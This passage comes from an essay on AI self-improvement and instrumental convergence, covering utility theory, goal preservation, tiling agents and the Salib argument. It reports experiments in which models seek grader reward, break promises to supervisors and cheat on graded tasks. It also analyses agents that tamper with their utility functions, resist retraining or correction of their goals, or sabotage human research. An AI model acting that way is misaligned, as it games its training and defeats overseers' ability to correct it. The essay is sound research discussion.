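Gaps do create a risk of loss. Suppose the agent can take the egg and a dollar now, or turn them down and then choose between the egg alone and the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar. So it might turn down the first offer and then take the egg, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had accepted.

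Thornley points out that nothing forces the agent to do this. It can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down the egg and the dollar, it must take the album, which it doesn't mind because it never preferred the egg.

The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its future choices. The agent would turn down an option X only if it could foresee a later option, Y, that was not worse than X. Having turned down X, it may be forbidden to choose a third option, Z, because Z is worse than X. If Y were worse than Z, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than X, which it is not. So Y is not worse than Z, and the agent can choose Y without acting against its preferences.

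An improvement loop could use the same policy. The earlier loop, which accepted any version it couldn't rank below the current one, went from B to C and then to A, which was worse than B on both tasks. If it had kept a log of the versions it gave up, it would have rejected A. The loop can't predict which edits it will encounter, which the proof requires, but it can save a copy of each old version and go back to it if it finds nothing better.

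Some critics reply that the policy gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it treats the album as better than the egg, just as an agent with a complete ranking might. This is partly right, but the ranking depends on the order in which the offers arrived. Two copies of the same agent could end up ranking the egg and the album in opposite orders, so the process wouldn't lead to any particular utility function.

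Another reply is a challenge to describe a capable, useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave foolishly. A loop that accepts only edits that do no harm on any task is a modest example. It is useful and can't get worse on any task, although it tends to stall. Its designers might well complete its preferences to get more progress, but that would be their decision, and the loop loses nothing by its own standard if they don't.

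Uncertainty creates a more technical difficulty for agents with incomplete preferences. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that, on any plausible theory of how such an agent should decide, it cannot both have transitive preferences and obey the Never Worse Principle. Under this principle, an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse.

A coin toss shows the tension. The left box holds the egg if the coin lands heads and the album if it lands tails, and the right box holds whichever the left box doesn't. Both boxes offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so it seems reasonable to be indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to the left box improves it, so by transitivity it should now be better than the right box. Yet however the coin lands, the right box's prize is no worse than the left box's prize plus the dollar, because adding a dollar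 to either the egg or the album doesn't make it better than the other. The Never Worse Principle therefore forbids the agent to prefer the left box.

In this example one of the links is indifference, and Thornley's policy requires transitivity only for strict preferences. Doody states the conflict for strict preferences, and that version would threaten the policy more directly. The agent could still avoid the conflict by giving up the Never Worse Principle.

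Gustafsson's book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, as Thornley notes. They therefore don't apply to an agent that can safely keep gaps in its preferences. This shows that removing mistakes that leave an agent worse off, which is all that Omohundro's third step provides, doesn't have to produce a single utility function. It doesn't show that advanced AI will have such gaps.

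### Whether every behaviour maximises something

The opposite complaint is that Omohundro's conclusion is too easy to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to describe any behaviour as utility maximisation. For any policy, meaning a rule that selects an action for every possible history, it defines a utility function that gives 1 at each step if the latest action is the one the policy selects, and 0 otherwise.

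The agent's total utility adds up these numbers, with each step counting for less than the one before by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the policy gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. Departing from the policy once, at the third step, would reduce the total by 0.9² = 0.81. No behaviour can score higher than 10, so the policy is optimal by construction.

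The recipe works on the driver who pays to circle between Memphis, Chicago and New York. The resulting utility function gives 1 for each move in the circle and ignores money, so going broke doesn't lower the driver's utility. The recipe also works on a program that prints random letters from a stored list. If utility can depend on the whole history of actions in this way, every system maximises some utility function, and saying that a system does so gives no basis for predicting its behaviour.

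One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on the final city and the money left, no utility function fits, because the driver gives up $300 to end where it began. This restores the argument but adds a premise about what the system cares about. The premise matters for Omohundro's wider conclusions, because he expected almost any utility maximiser to seek energy, matter and computing power. That follows for a system whose utility depends on results that more resources would help it achieve, but not for one whose utility function merely rewards whatever it was going to do anyway.

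Prediction is a better test. A utility function is informative about a system if it is much shorter than a list of the system's actions and correctly predicts what the system will do in situations nobody used to construct it. "Wins as many games as possible" passes this test for a chess program. The function that Everitt and colleagues construct can't pass, because one has to know the whole policy to write it down.

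### Abilities without a fixed goal, and goals that shift

A system could also improve at planning and problem-solving without having a fixed overarching goal. A coding agent, for example, gets a new goal from its user in each session. It may fix a crash in one session and redesign a web page in the next, using the same skills in searching files, writing code and checking the result. Better search helps with both tasks, and the agent doesn't need a single objective behind them.

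People, a more familiar case, have general intelligence and revise their aims as they learn. Omohundro accepted that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of human behaviour, but he expected it to fit AI much better because AI could inspect and repair itself. So he could reply that flexible goals are a stage systems pass through. A coding agent that ranks edits to its own tools differently every day may undo its own work, so it has good reason to rank them consistently. But the ranking could be part of its designers' acceptance test, with no matching goal in the agent.

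Fixing a utility function in advance is also difficult in practice, because designers have to decide what the function is defined over. For example, an AI might be meant to make as many paperclips as possible. If its utility depends on what its cameras show, it gains nothing from paperclips that are out of sight, and it might do best to keep its cameras on a pile of them. The function would also have no rule for data from a new kind of sensor. The alternative is to define utility over the AI's internal model of the world, but then the designers have to know how a future, much more capable version will represent paperclips.

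The difficulty gets worse as the system learns new concepts. Suppose a coding agent's utility function counts "working programs", and the agent later learns that only some working programs resist attack. The old function doesn't settle whether an insecure program still counts. Instead of writing rules for such cases, designers can train a neural network on examples of good and bad outcomes. This learned utility function could grow along with the agent's concepts, but new examples could also change it, so the agent would have a single objective at any given moment but not a fixed one.

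Checking preferences for consistency also takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion possible outcomes, and ten more multiply that by 1,024. An agent can avoid comparing outcomes pair by pair if it calculates a score for each one from a formula, since scores can't form a cycle. But a simple formula may misrepresent what the agent or its designers care about. An adversary also needs computing power to find a profitable sequence of trades, and an agent can stop dealing with anyone it keeps losing to.

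Omohundro's argument allows for some of this, because he expected systems to remove weaknesses only when the benefit justified the effort. A system could then stop improving its preferences well before they were fully consistent. His reasoning still suggests a direction of change, since a self-improving system has reason to remove the inconsistencies that harm it most.

### Whether trained models seek reward

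Current systems have not rewritten themselves as Omohundro imagined, but developers train them heavily on numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This might produce a model whose own goal is to get high scores from the grader. Such a model is hard to recognise because, whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, it acts just like a model that aims to do what its developers want.

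*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style, while the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

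The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that everyone else shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law favored it, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

To check the method, the researchers also trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

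The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 altered versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the fourth was European law, as a control). On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, versions of later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The outcomes of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have strengthened every authority's influence.

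Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The invented documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
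|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint showed a similar sensitivity in a task that gave it an incentive to falsify reports. This result also partly answers the worry about empty descriptions, because the short statement "This model does what the grader rewards" predicted how the model's behaviour would change when the researchers altered its beliefs.

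Even so, these results show a tendency rather than one stable objective. It grew during training, so the model's goal was not fixed then. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, since a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

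Reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways that don't serve the intended objective, made two models shift further towards the grader's preferred style, but by very different amounts. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

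### How training spreads a tendency

A tendency can spread through training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait goes together with success.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, so the overall success rate is 62 per cent. If a round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its success rate, the new share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader is

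(0.10 × 0.80) / 0.62 = 12.9 per cent

If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 66 per cent after ten rounds. The calculation would be the same if thinking about the grader didn't cause success but tended to occur in attempts that were more careful for other reasons.

The paper's simplest experiment used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and the researchers gave the actions a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with reward and rarer when negatively correlated. The experiment shows how training can spread a habit, which is much less than showing that training produces a utility function.

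Variety in training may favour reward-seeking in particular. If a developer divides 10,000 practice attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each kind, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In either case, it could practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 attempts. A toy model in *Physics of RL* yields this sort of trade-off, and enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant there even if it starts out very rare.

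A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that reward-seeking has an advantage only if it transfers from one kind of task to another better than the model can learn each local skill. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework tracks how often traits occur, and several can spread at once, so it doesn't imply that a model will end up with one objective.

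Training can also select very narrow motivations. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* counts "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation, because it helps predict what a model will write. A model could have thousands of these without a long-term goal that connects them.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a model can behave very differently in different settings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated often and inventively on graded tasks. But it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it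 that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

A single utility function could describe this model by scoring the same action differently depending on whether a grader is in view. But someone who had watched the model only on ungraded tasks would have fitted a different function and wrongly predicted that the model would keep refusing when a grader was in view.

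## Whether an improving agent would keep its goal fixed

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its goal, but Omohundro expected it to leave the goal alone. The agent would judge any rewrite by its present goal, and a version with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the present one.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games. It wins 10 a day and has 100 days left, so it expects 1,000 wins. One possible rewrite would speed up its search and raise its wins to 12 a day. Another would change its goal to winning checkers games, and it would win 50 of those a day. After the second rewrite, the robot would value its 5,000 checkers wins, but it would win no chess games. Because it judges both rewrites by its current goal, it accepts the first and rejects the second.

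There are exceptions, though. A third rewrite might make the robot care equally about both games but play so much faster that it wins 12 of each per day. The robot should prefer this rewrite to staying as it is, because it would win 1,200 chess games. The gain in ability outweighs the loss of part of its goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the commonly proposed "convergent" goals, which are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. If the list is right, we can predict that an agent will protect its goal even if we don't know what that goal is.

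### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action has two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The environment then returns an observation, and the new version of the agent chooses the next action.

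The three agents differ in how they value the future:

Hedonistic = E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

Ignorant = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], assuming the present policy stays in charge

Realistic = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], allowing for changes of policy

Here *h₁* is the history up to the end of step 1, *u₁* is the agent's utility function at the start, and *u₂* is the one its first action selects. As before, the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewritten version of itself would act differently.

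Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types its moves and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility is the reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and careless play earns 0.1. If the agent keeps its utility function, its total is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it installs the new utility function while making one more good move, its successor has no reason to play well, so the true total is 0.6 + (0.1 × 9) = 1.5.

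| Agent | Value it gives to leaving itself alone | Value it gives to using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves itself alone |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because the new function awards 1 at every step, and no policy can score higher. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting utility to a constant 1 is always optimal for such an agent. After the change, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who build an agent to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, may give it an incentive to change its utility function in this way.

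The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it rewrites itself, so it expects a rewrite to make no difference. It doesn't want to damage itself, but has no reason to guard against doing so by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of the realistic agent acts as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. An agent that acts optimally won't install a successor that would make a worse choice after some observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so that choice would lower the expected utility of installing the successor. Any successor the agent does install must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

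The agent can still make harmless changes. It might install a program that makes the same choices in less time, or one that would act badly only in situations the agent will never reach. Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but damaging itself is optimal for it too. The newer theorem covers all of the realistic agent's optimal policies, so it holds however the agent chooses among them.

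The theorem rests on some strong assumptions:

- The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- It knows how each rewrite would change its later behaviour.
- A rewrite affects utility and observations only through what the agent then does.
- Nobody else changes the agent.

A fixed goal also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it gives a high reward for lost games. Omohundro described a similar robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot can increase that number directly without changing its goal, which was never the one its designers intended.

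A realistic agent would also protect a goal that its designers got wrong, and resist their attempts to correct it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* makes the related point that an AI able to change itself need not choose the changes we would like. A realistic agent would also resist having its goal updated through learning. Suppose engineers retrain a coding agent's utility function on each month's customer ratings. The January version expects the February version to pursue slightly different things, so stopping the retraining would better serve its current goal. Designers who want an objective that improves over time therefore can't count on a realistic agent to cooperate.

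### Whether it is irrational to abandon a goal

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that the case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, and that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it.

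Southan and colleagues give the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, while she still has the goal, and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall. They conclude that she is not irrational on either day.

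A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Pressing the button is therefore a necessary step towards her goal, like buying the paint.

The critic's reply seems right for an agent that chooses actions by their effect on whether the wall ends up blue. If "having a goal" means something weaker, such as pursuing an end for as long as one happens to have it, Marian can drop the goal without making a mistake. Another participant wrote formulas for the two kinds of agent. One values future results by its present standards, and the other by whatever standards it has at the time. The first preserves its goal, and the second would switch to one that is very easy to achieve. These correspond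 to Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic agents, although one of the paper's co-authors denied that its argument was about hedonistic agents.

If two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes from tomorrow, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either. An agent that plans even two steps ahead and judges outcomes by its present goal would normally avoid the change.

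Southan and colleagues' paper shows that knowing an agent is rational isn't enough to tell whether it will keep its goal. We also need to know how the agent evaluates its future. The paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. In the discussion, the co-author agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

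### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

A realistic agent may have reason to change its utility function. Omohundro gave three cases, all of which arise because the agent physically stores the function.

An agent may have reason to change its goal if the goal refers to its own storage. For example, if an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best to overwrite the function. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to want such a system. An agent may also have reason to change its utility function if the function takes up a lot of memory, in which case it deletes parts that it doesn't expect to use. A robot that will never see a chessboard again could delete its detailed preferences about chess openings.

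He found the third case more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. An agent may deter an attack by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the change to its enemies. Without the change, they would not believe the threat, because revenge would do the agent more harm than good. If the deterrent works, the agent never has to take revenge.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose an agent wants only to solve programming tasks, and the owner of some computers is willing to lend them for a month. The owner can read the agent's code. The possible results are:

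| What happens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The owner refuses to lend | 200 |
| The owner lends and the agent returns the computers | 500 |
| The owner lends and the agent keeps the computers | 900 |

An agent could solve more tasks with borrowed computers, but its present goal would lead it to keep them. The owner can see this and refuses to lend them, so the agent solves 200 tasks. If the agent adds to its utility function a large penalty for keeping borrowed property, the owner will lend the computers and the agent will solve 500. The agent therefore achieves more of its old goal by replacing it. Pretending to change wouldn't work, because the owner would notice.

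The change of goal also lasts. Once the agent has the computers, it may be strong enough to keep them, but it no longer wants to. Its old self would have preferred to switch back to the old goal at that point, but the owner wouldn't have lent the computers if that had seemed possible.

This kind of change helps an agent only when the agent depends on how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to bargain, while one surrounded by equally powerful rivals might have to make repeated concessions until little of its original goal was left.

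None of these cases contradicts the theorem about realistic agents, because they all break its assumption that a rewrite matters only through what the agent does next. The self-referring goal makes utility depend on the stored function, a smaller function frees up memory, and the owner reacts to what is in the code. The agent still judges every change by its present goal, but it can sometimes achieve that goal better by replacing it.

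### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem has a more basic limitation as an account of self-improvement, because it concerns an agent that already acts optimally and so cannot get better at making decisions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

They considered four imperfections. The agent may choose actions that are not quite the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Only the first makes the possible damage grow over time. If each choice can fall short of the best by up to ε, the most the agent can be losing after *t* steps of possible self-modification is

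min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the greatest total utility that any agent could get. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, this maximum is 10, and the formula gives:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The losses grow because the agent discounts the future. Suppose it installs a version that will act perfectly for 66 steps and achieve nothing from then on. Judged from the present, the loss is at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, so an agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 might make the change. By step 67, it has lost everything it could still have achieved. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself could choose again at every step, so a single small mistake couldn't bind it for ever.

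A slightly wrong utility function is much less dangerous in this respect. If it is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the largest possible loss is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and self-modification doesn't increase it. The agent optimises perfectly for its slightly wrong goal and passes the same goal on. If the agent's beliefs are off by 0.01, the largest possible loss is about 1.65, and self-modification doesn't increase that either.

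These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite anything at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. But given their result, we can't infer from the earlier theorem that an almost perfect agent would almost perfectly preserve its goal.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A cautious agent might try to avoid such mistakes by demanding a proof that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can then approve similar agents themselves. The paper calls these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest design runs into a problem in mathematical logic.

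Suppose the parent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will face choices that the parent can't foresee, such as whether to delete a certain file next year. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will delete the file only if it proves that this is safe.
2. Anything the successor proves is true.
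3. So if the successor deletes the file, it will be safe.

If both agents use the same system of axioms and rules, the second step is the problem. By Löb's theorem, a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. So the parent can't prove in general that statements proved in its own system are true.

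An agent that can't prove its own proof system sound can give its successor a weaker one that it can prove sound. But that successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so a parent that starts ten levels up will run out after ten generations. This makes the approach poorly suited to open-ended self-improvement. A Gödel machine would face the same difficulty if it had to justify a rewrite by trusting whatever the new version went on to prove.

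An agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some first results on preservation for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle to agents that insist on proof, not to self-improvement in general. But an agent that gives up proof accepts some risk that its successor will have a different goal.

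### Whether an unsure agent would improve at all

Kruel saw this risk as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. One of his premises was that an AI's goal must stay stable as the AI improves. The argument is that a paperclip maximiser serves its goal by making sure future versions maximise paperclips too, so before improving itself it must work out how to guarantee this, using the limited intelligence it starts with. If the problem is too hard, the AI never starts improving. If the problem gets harder as the AI becomes more capable, improvement may stall later.

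Omohundro (2008) saw the incentive to improve as too strong to suppress. He expected that a system designed to feel "revulsion" at changing its own machine code would get the same benefits another way, for example by building other systems. But building another system doesn't solve the problem if the system can't trust a more capable successor.

Salib (2024) develops this objection in most detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that an AI considering a more powerful successor faces the same alignment problem that people face with AI. If an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable successor with a different goal, the two will compete for resources. Giving the successor the same goal may not prevent this. If that goal is "maximise the paperclips that I make", each AI will try to take the metal for itself, and the more capable one will probably get it.

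The first AI could instead train its successor on the same objective function, with shared credit for every paperclip. This fails if an AI learns a goal that differs from its training objective, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

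An AI trained to make paperclips by bending wire might come to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would do better on the training objective because it makes more paperclips, but it wouldn't pursue what the first AI values. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that neither it nor anyone else knows how to read.

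Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. He expects recognising the risk to come first, since most people can already understand it, and alignment to come last. An AI that could improve itself but not yet align a successor would choose to wait, and progress would level off at roughly human ability "if AIs have their way". He adds that if alignment is easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself safely without waiting, but people would probably have solved alignment too, since they can already improve AI.

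The argument is strongest for retraining and for building new models. Giving a coding agent a new search tool does not change its weights, and Salib accepts that faster hardware is a comparatively low-risk improvement. But even a small edit can change what an agent pursues, as the lasting instruction to bypass certificate checks did in the earlier example. An agent might also plan to try a change and reverse it if its goal shifted. Salib replies that a successor with a different goal would want to keep that goal, so it would not cooperate. The old version would have to stay in control during the trial, which gets harder as the new version becomes more capable.

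### The gamble

Salib shows that self-improvement could be risky for an AI, but an agent can rationally take risks. Suppose an agent produces 10 units a day of whatever it values. An improved version would produce 100 if it kept the same goal and 0 if it didn't. If *p* is the chance that the goal survives, the agent should go ahead when

100p > 10, or p > 0.1

So even a 1 in 5 chance of keeping the goal would be good enough. The threshold depends on how much the agent stands to gain. An improvement from 10 units to 12 is worth the risk only if *p* is above 83 per cent. The threshold also rises if failure would destroy value rather than just produce none. If a successor with the wrong goal would destroy 50 units a day of what the agent had already made, the tenfold improvement would be worth the risk only if *p* were above 40 per cent.

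But the agent could also improve itself later. Suppose it has 1,000 days left and a 30 per cent chance of keeping its goal if it improves today. If it first spends 100 days studying alignment, the chance rises to 90 per cent, and it can go on producing 10 units a day while it studies.

Never improve = 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units

Improve now = 0.3 × 100 × 1,000 = 30,000 units

Study first = (10 × 100) + (0.9 × 100 × 900) = 82,000 units

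In this case, Salib's pause is the best choice, though improving immediately is still better than never improving. The pause may be short if AIs are good at alignment research, and the Claude agents' early results on supervising stronger models suggest they could be.

Outside pressure can also end the pause early. If the agent's developers will replace it with another company's model in 50 days unless it has improved by then, a plan to study for 100 days yields only 500 units before it is replaced, so improving today is much better. Salib thinks AIs might avoid such races by inspecting each other's code, by sabotaging human research, or because only a few of them could improve themselves at first. Sabotage would require AIs that are capable enough to hold back the whole field but have not yet been overtaken by it, which seems likely to be true only for a short period.

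Repeated gambles lead to a stranger result. Suppose each round of improvement doubles output with a 90 per cent chance and otherwise destroys the goal. Expected output grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 each round, so an agent that wants as many units as possible should always accept another round. After 50 rounds, the chance that its goal has survived is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. An agent that cares about nothing but its present goal would thus make choices that almost certainly end with a different one. (If extra units matter less and less to it as they accumulate, it will stop earlier.)

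This is a serious problem for Kruel's premise. An agent can start improving without a guarantee that its goal will stay stable, and it may keep improving as the goal becomes less likely to survive.

### Systems that don't care about their successors' goals

All of this assumes that an agent cares what its successor will want. A coding agent told to speed up a program for training AI models will typically look for operations to combine, then test whether the results still match. It is unlikely to consider whether the trained model will share its goals. It may resemble what Everitt and colleagues call the ignorant agent, or it may have no goal that extends beyond the session.

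Salib regards tools with no awareness of their own situation as a serious danger if people use them to improve AI, but he doesn't count this as self-improvement because the tools don't pursue goals of their own. It does count under the broader definition used here, and it is closer to current practice at companies such as Anthropic. Language models can explain the risk Salib describes, yet they still help build their successors. This shows that AI can help improve AI before anyone solves alignment, but it doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that have goals to protect and some say in whether the improvement happens.

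Competition would also favour systems that are willing to build successors. If 100 AIs could each build a more capable successor, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Otherwise, at least one would build a successor, either because it didn't care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly expected to control them. Copies of one model might all decide the same way, which would make it more likely that they all refused, but also that they all went ahead.

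Ability can therefore grow across a series of systems whose goals keep changing, as long as the test that selects them stays consistent. The chess robot might build a better planner that prefers checkers, which might then build a still better planner that prefers Go. Judged by the first robot's goal, the process would have failed at the first step, but each robot would do better than the last on a test of planning across many games.

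## How pursuing one objective can produce gains on many tasks

The last of those robots is better at planning because somebody tested planning on many games. But a system can also improve at many tasks while pursuing a single objective. The objective may be narrow but require skills that are useful elsewhere, or it may be average performance across many tasks.

### Self-improvement as an investment

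Suppose an agent produces one unit a day of whatever it values and has 100 days left. It can spend 10 of those days rewriting its software and producing nothing, then work 1.5 times as fast.

Carry on as before = 1 × 100 = 100 units

Improve first = 1.5 × (100 − 10) = 135 units

With only 12 days left, improving first would yield 1.5 × 2 = 3 units instead of 12. More generally, if the agent has *T* days and an improvement takes *d* days and multiplies output by *m*, the agent gains when

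m × (T − d) > T, or m > T / (T − d)

The right-hand side is the break-even multiplier. For an improvement that takes 10 days, it falls quickly as the time available grows:

| Days left | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|
| 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 |

An agent with 10 days or fewer should never make this improvement, however large the gain. As the available time grows without limit, the break-even multiplier approaches 1, so almost any permanent gain is worth having. Omohundro relied on this when he said a system that learns faster or uses more efficient algorithms will perform better "forever".

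A small goal, like a short life, can make self-improvement not worth the time. An agent that needs only 12 units can finish in 12 days, but it would take 10 + 12/1.5 = 18 days if it improved itself first. Self-improvement saves time only if the agent needs more than 30 units. For the same reason, Kruel's AI had no use for a faster program when its goal was to compute 10 digits of pi.

The break-even multiplier also depends on how impatient the agent is. If the agent has unlimited time but each day's output counts γ times as much as the previous day's, waiting *d* days multiplies the value of everything that follows by γᵈ, so the break-even multiplier is 1/γᵈ. For a 10-day improvement, this is 1.11 if γ is 0.99 and 2.87 if γ is 0.9. An agent with a γ of 0.9 would therefore turn down the 1.5-fold speed-up, even if it were permanent.

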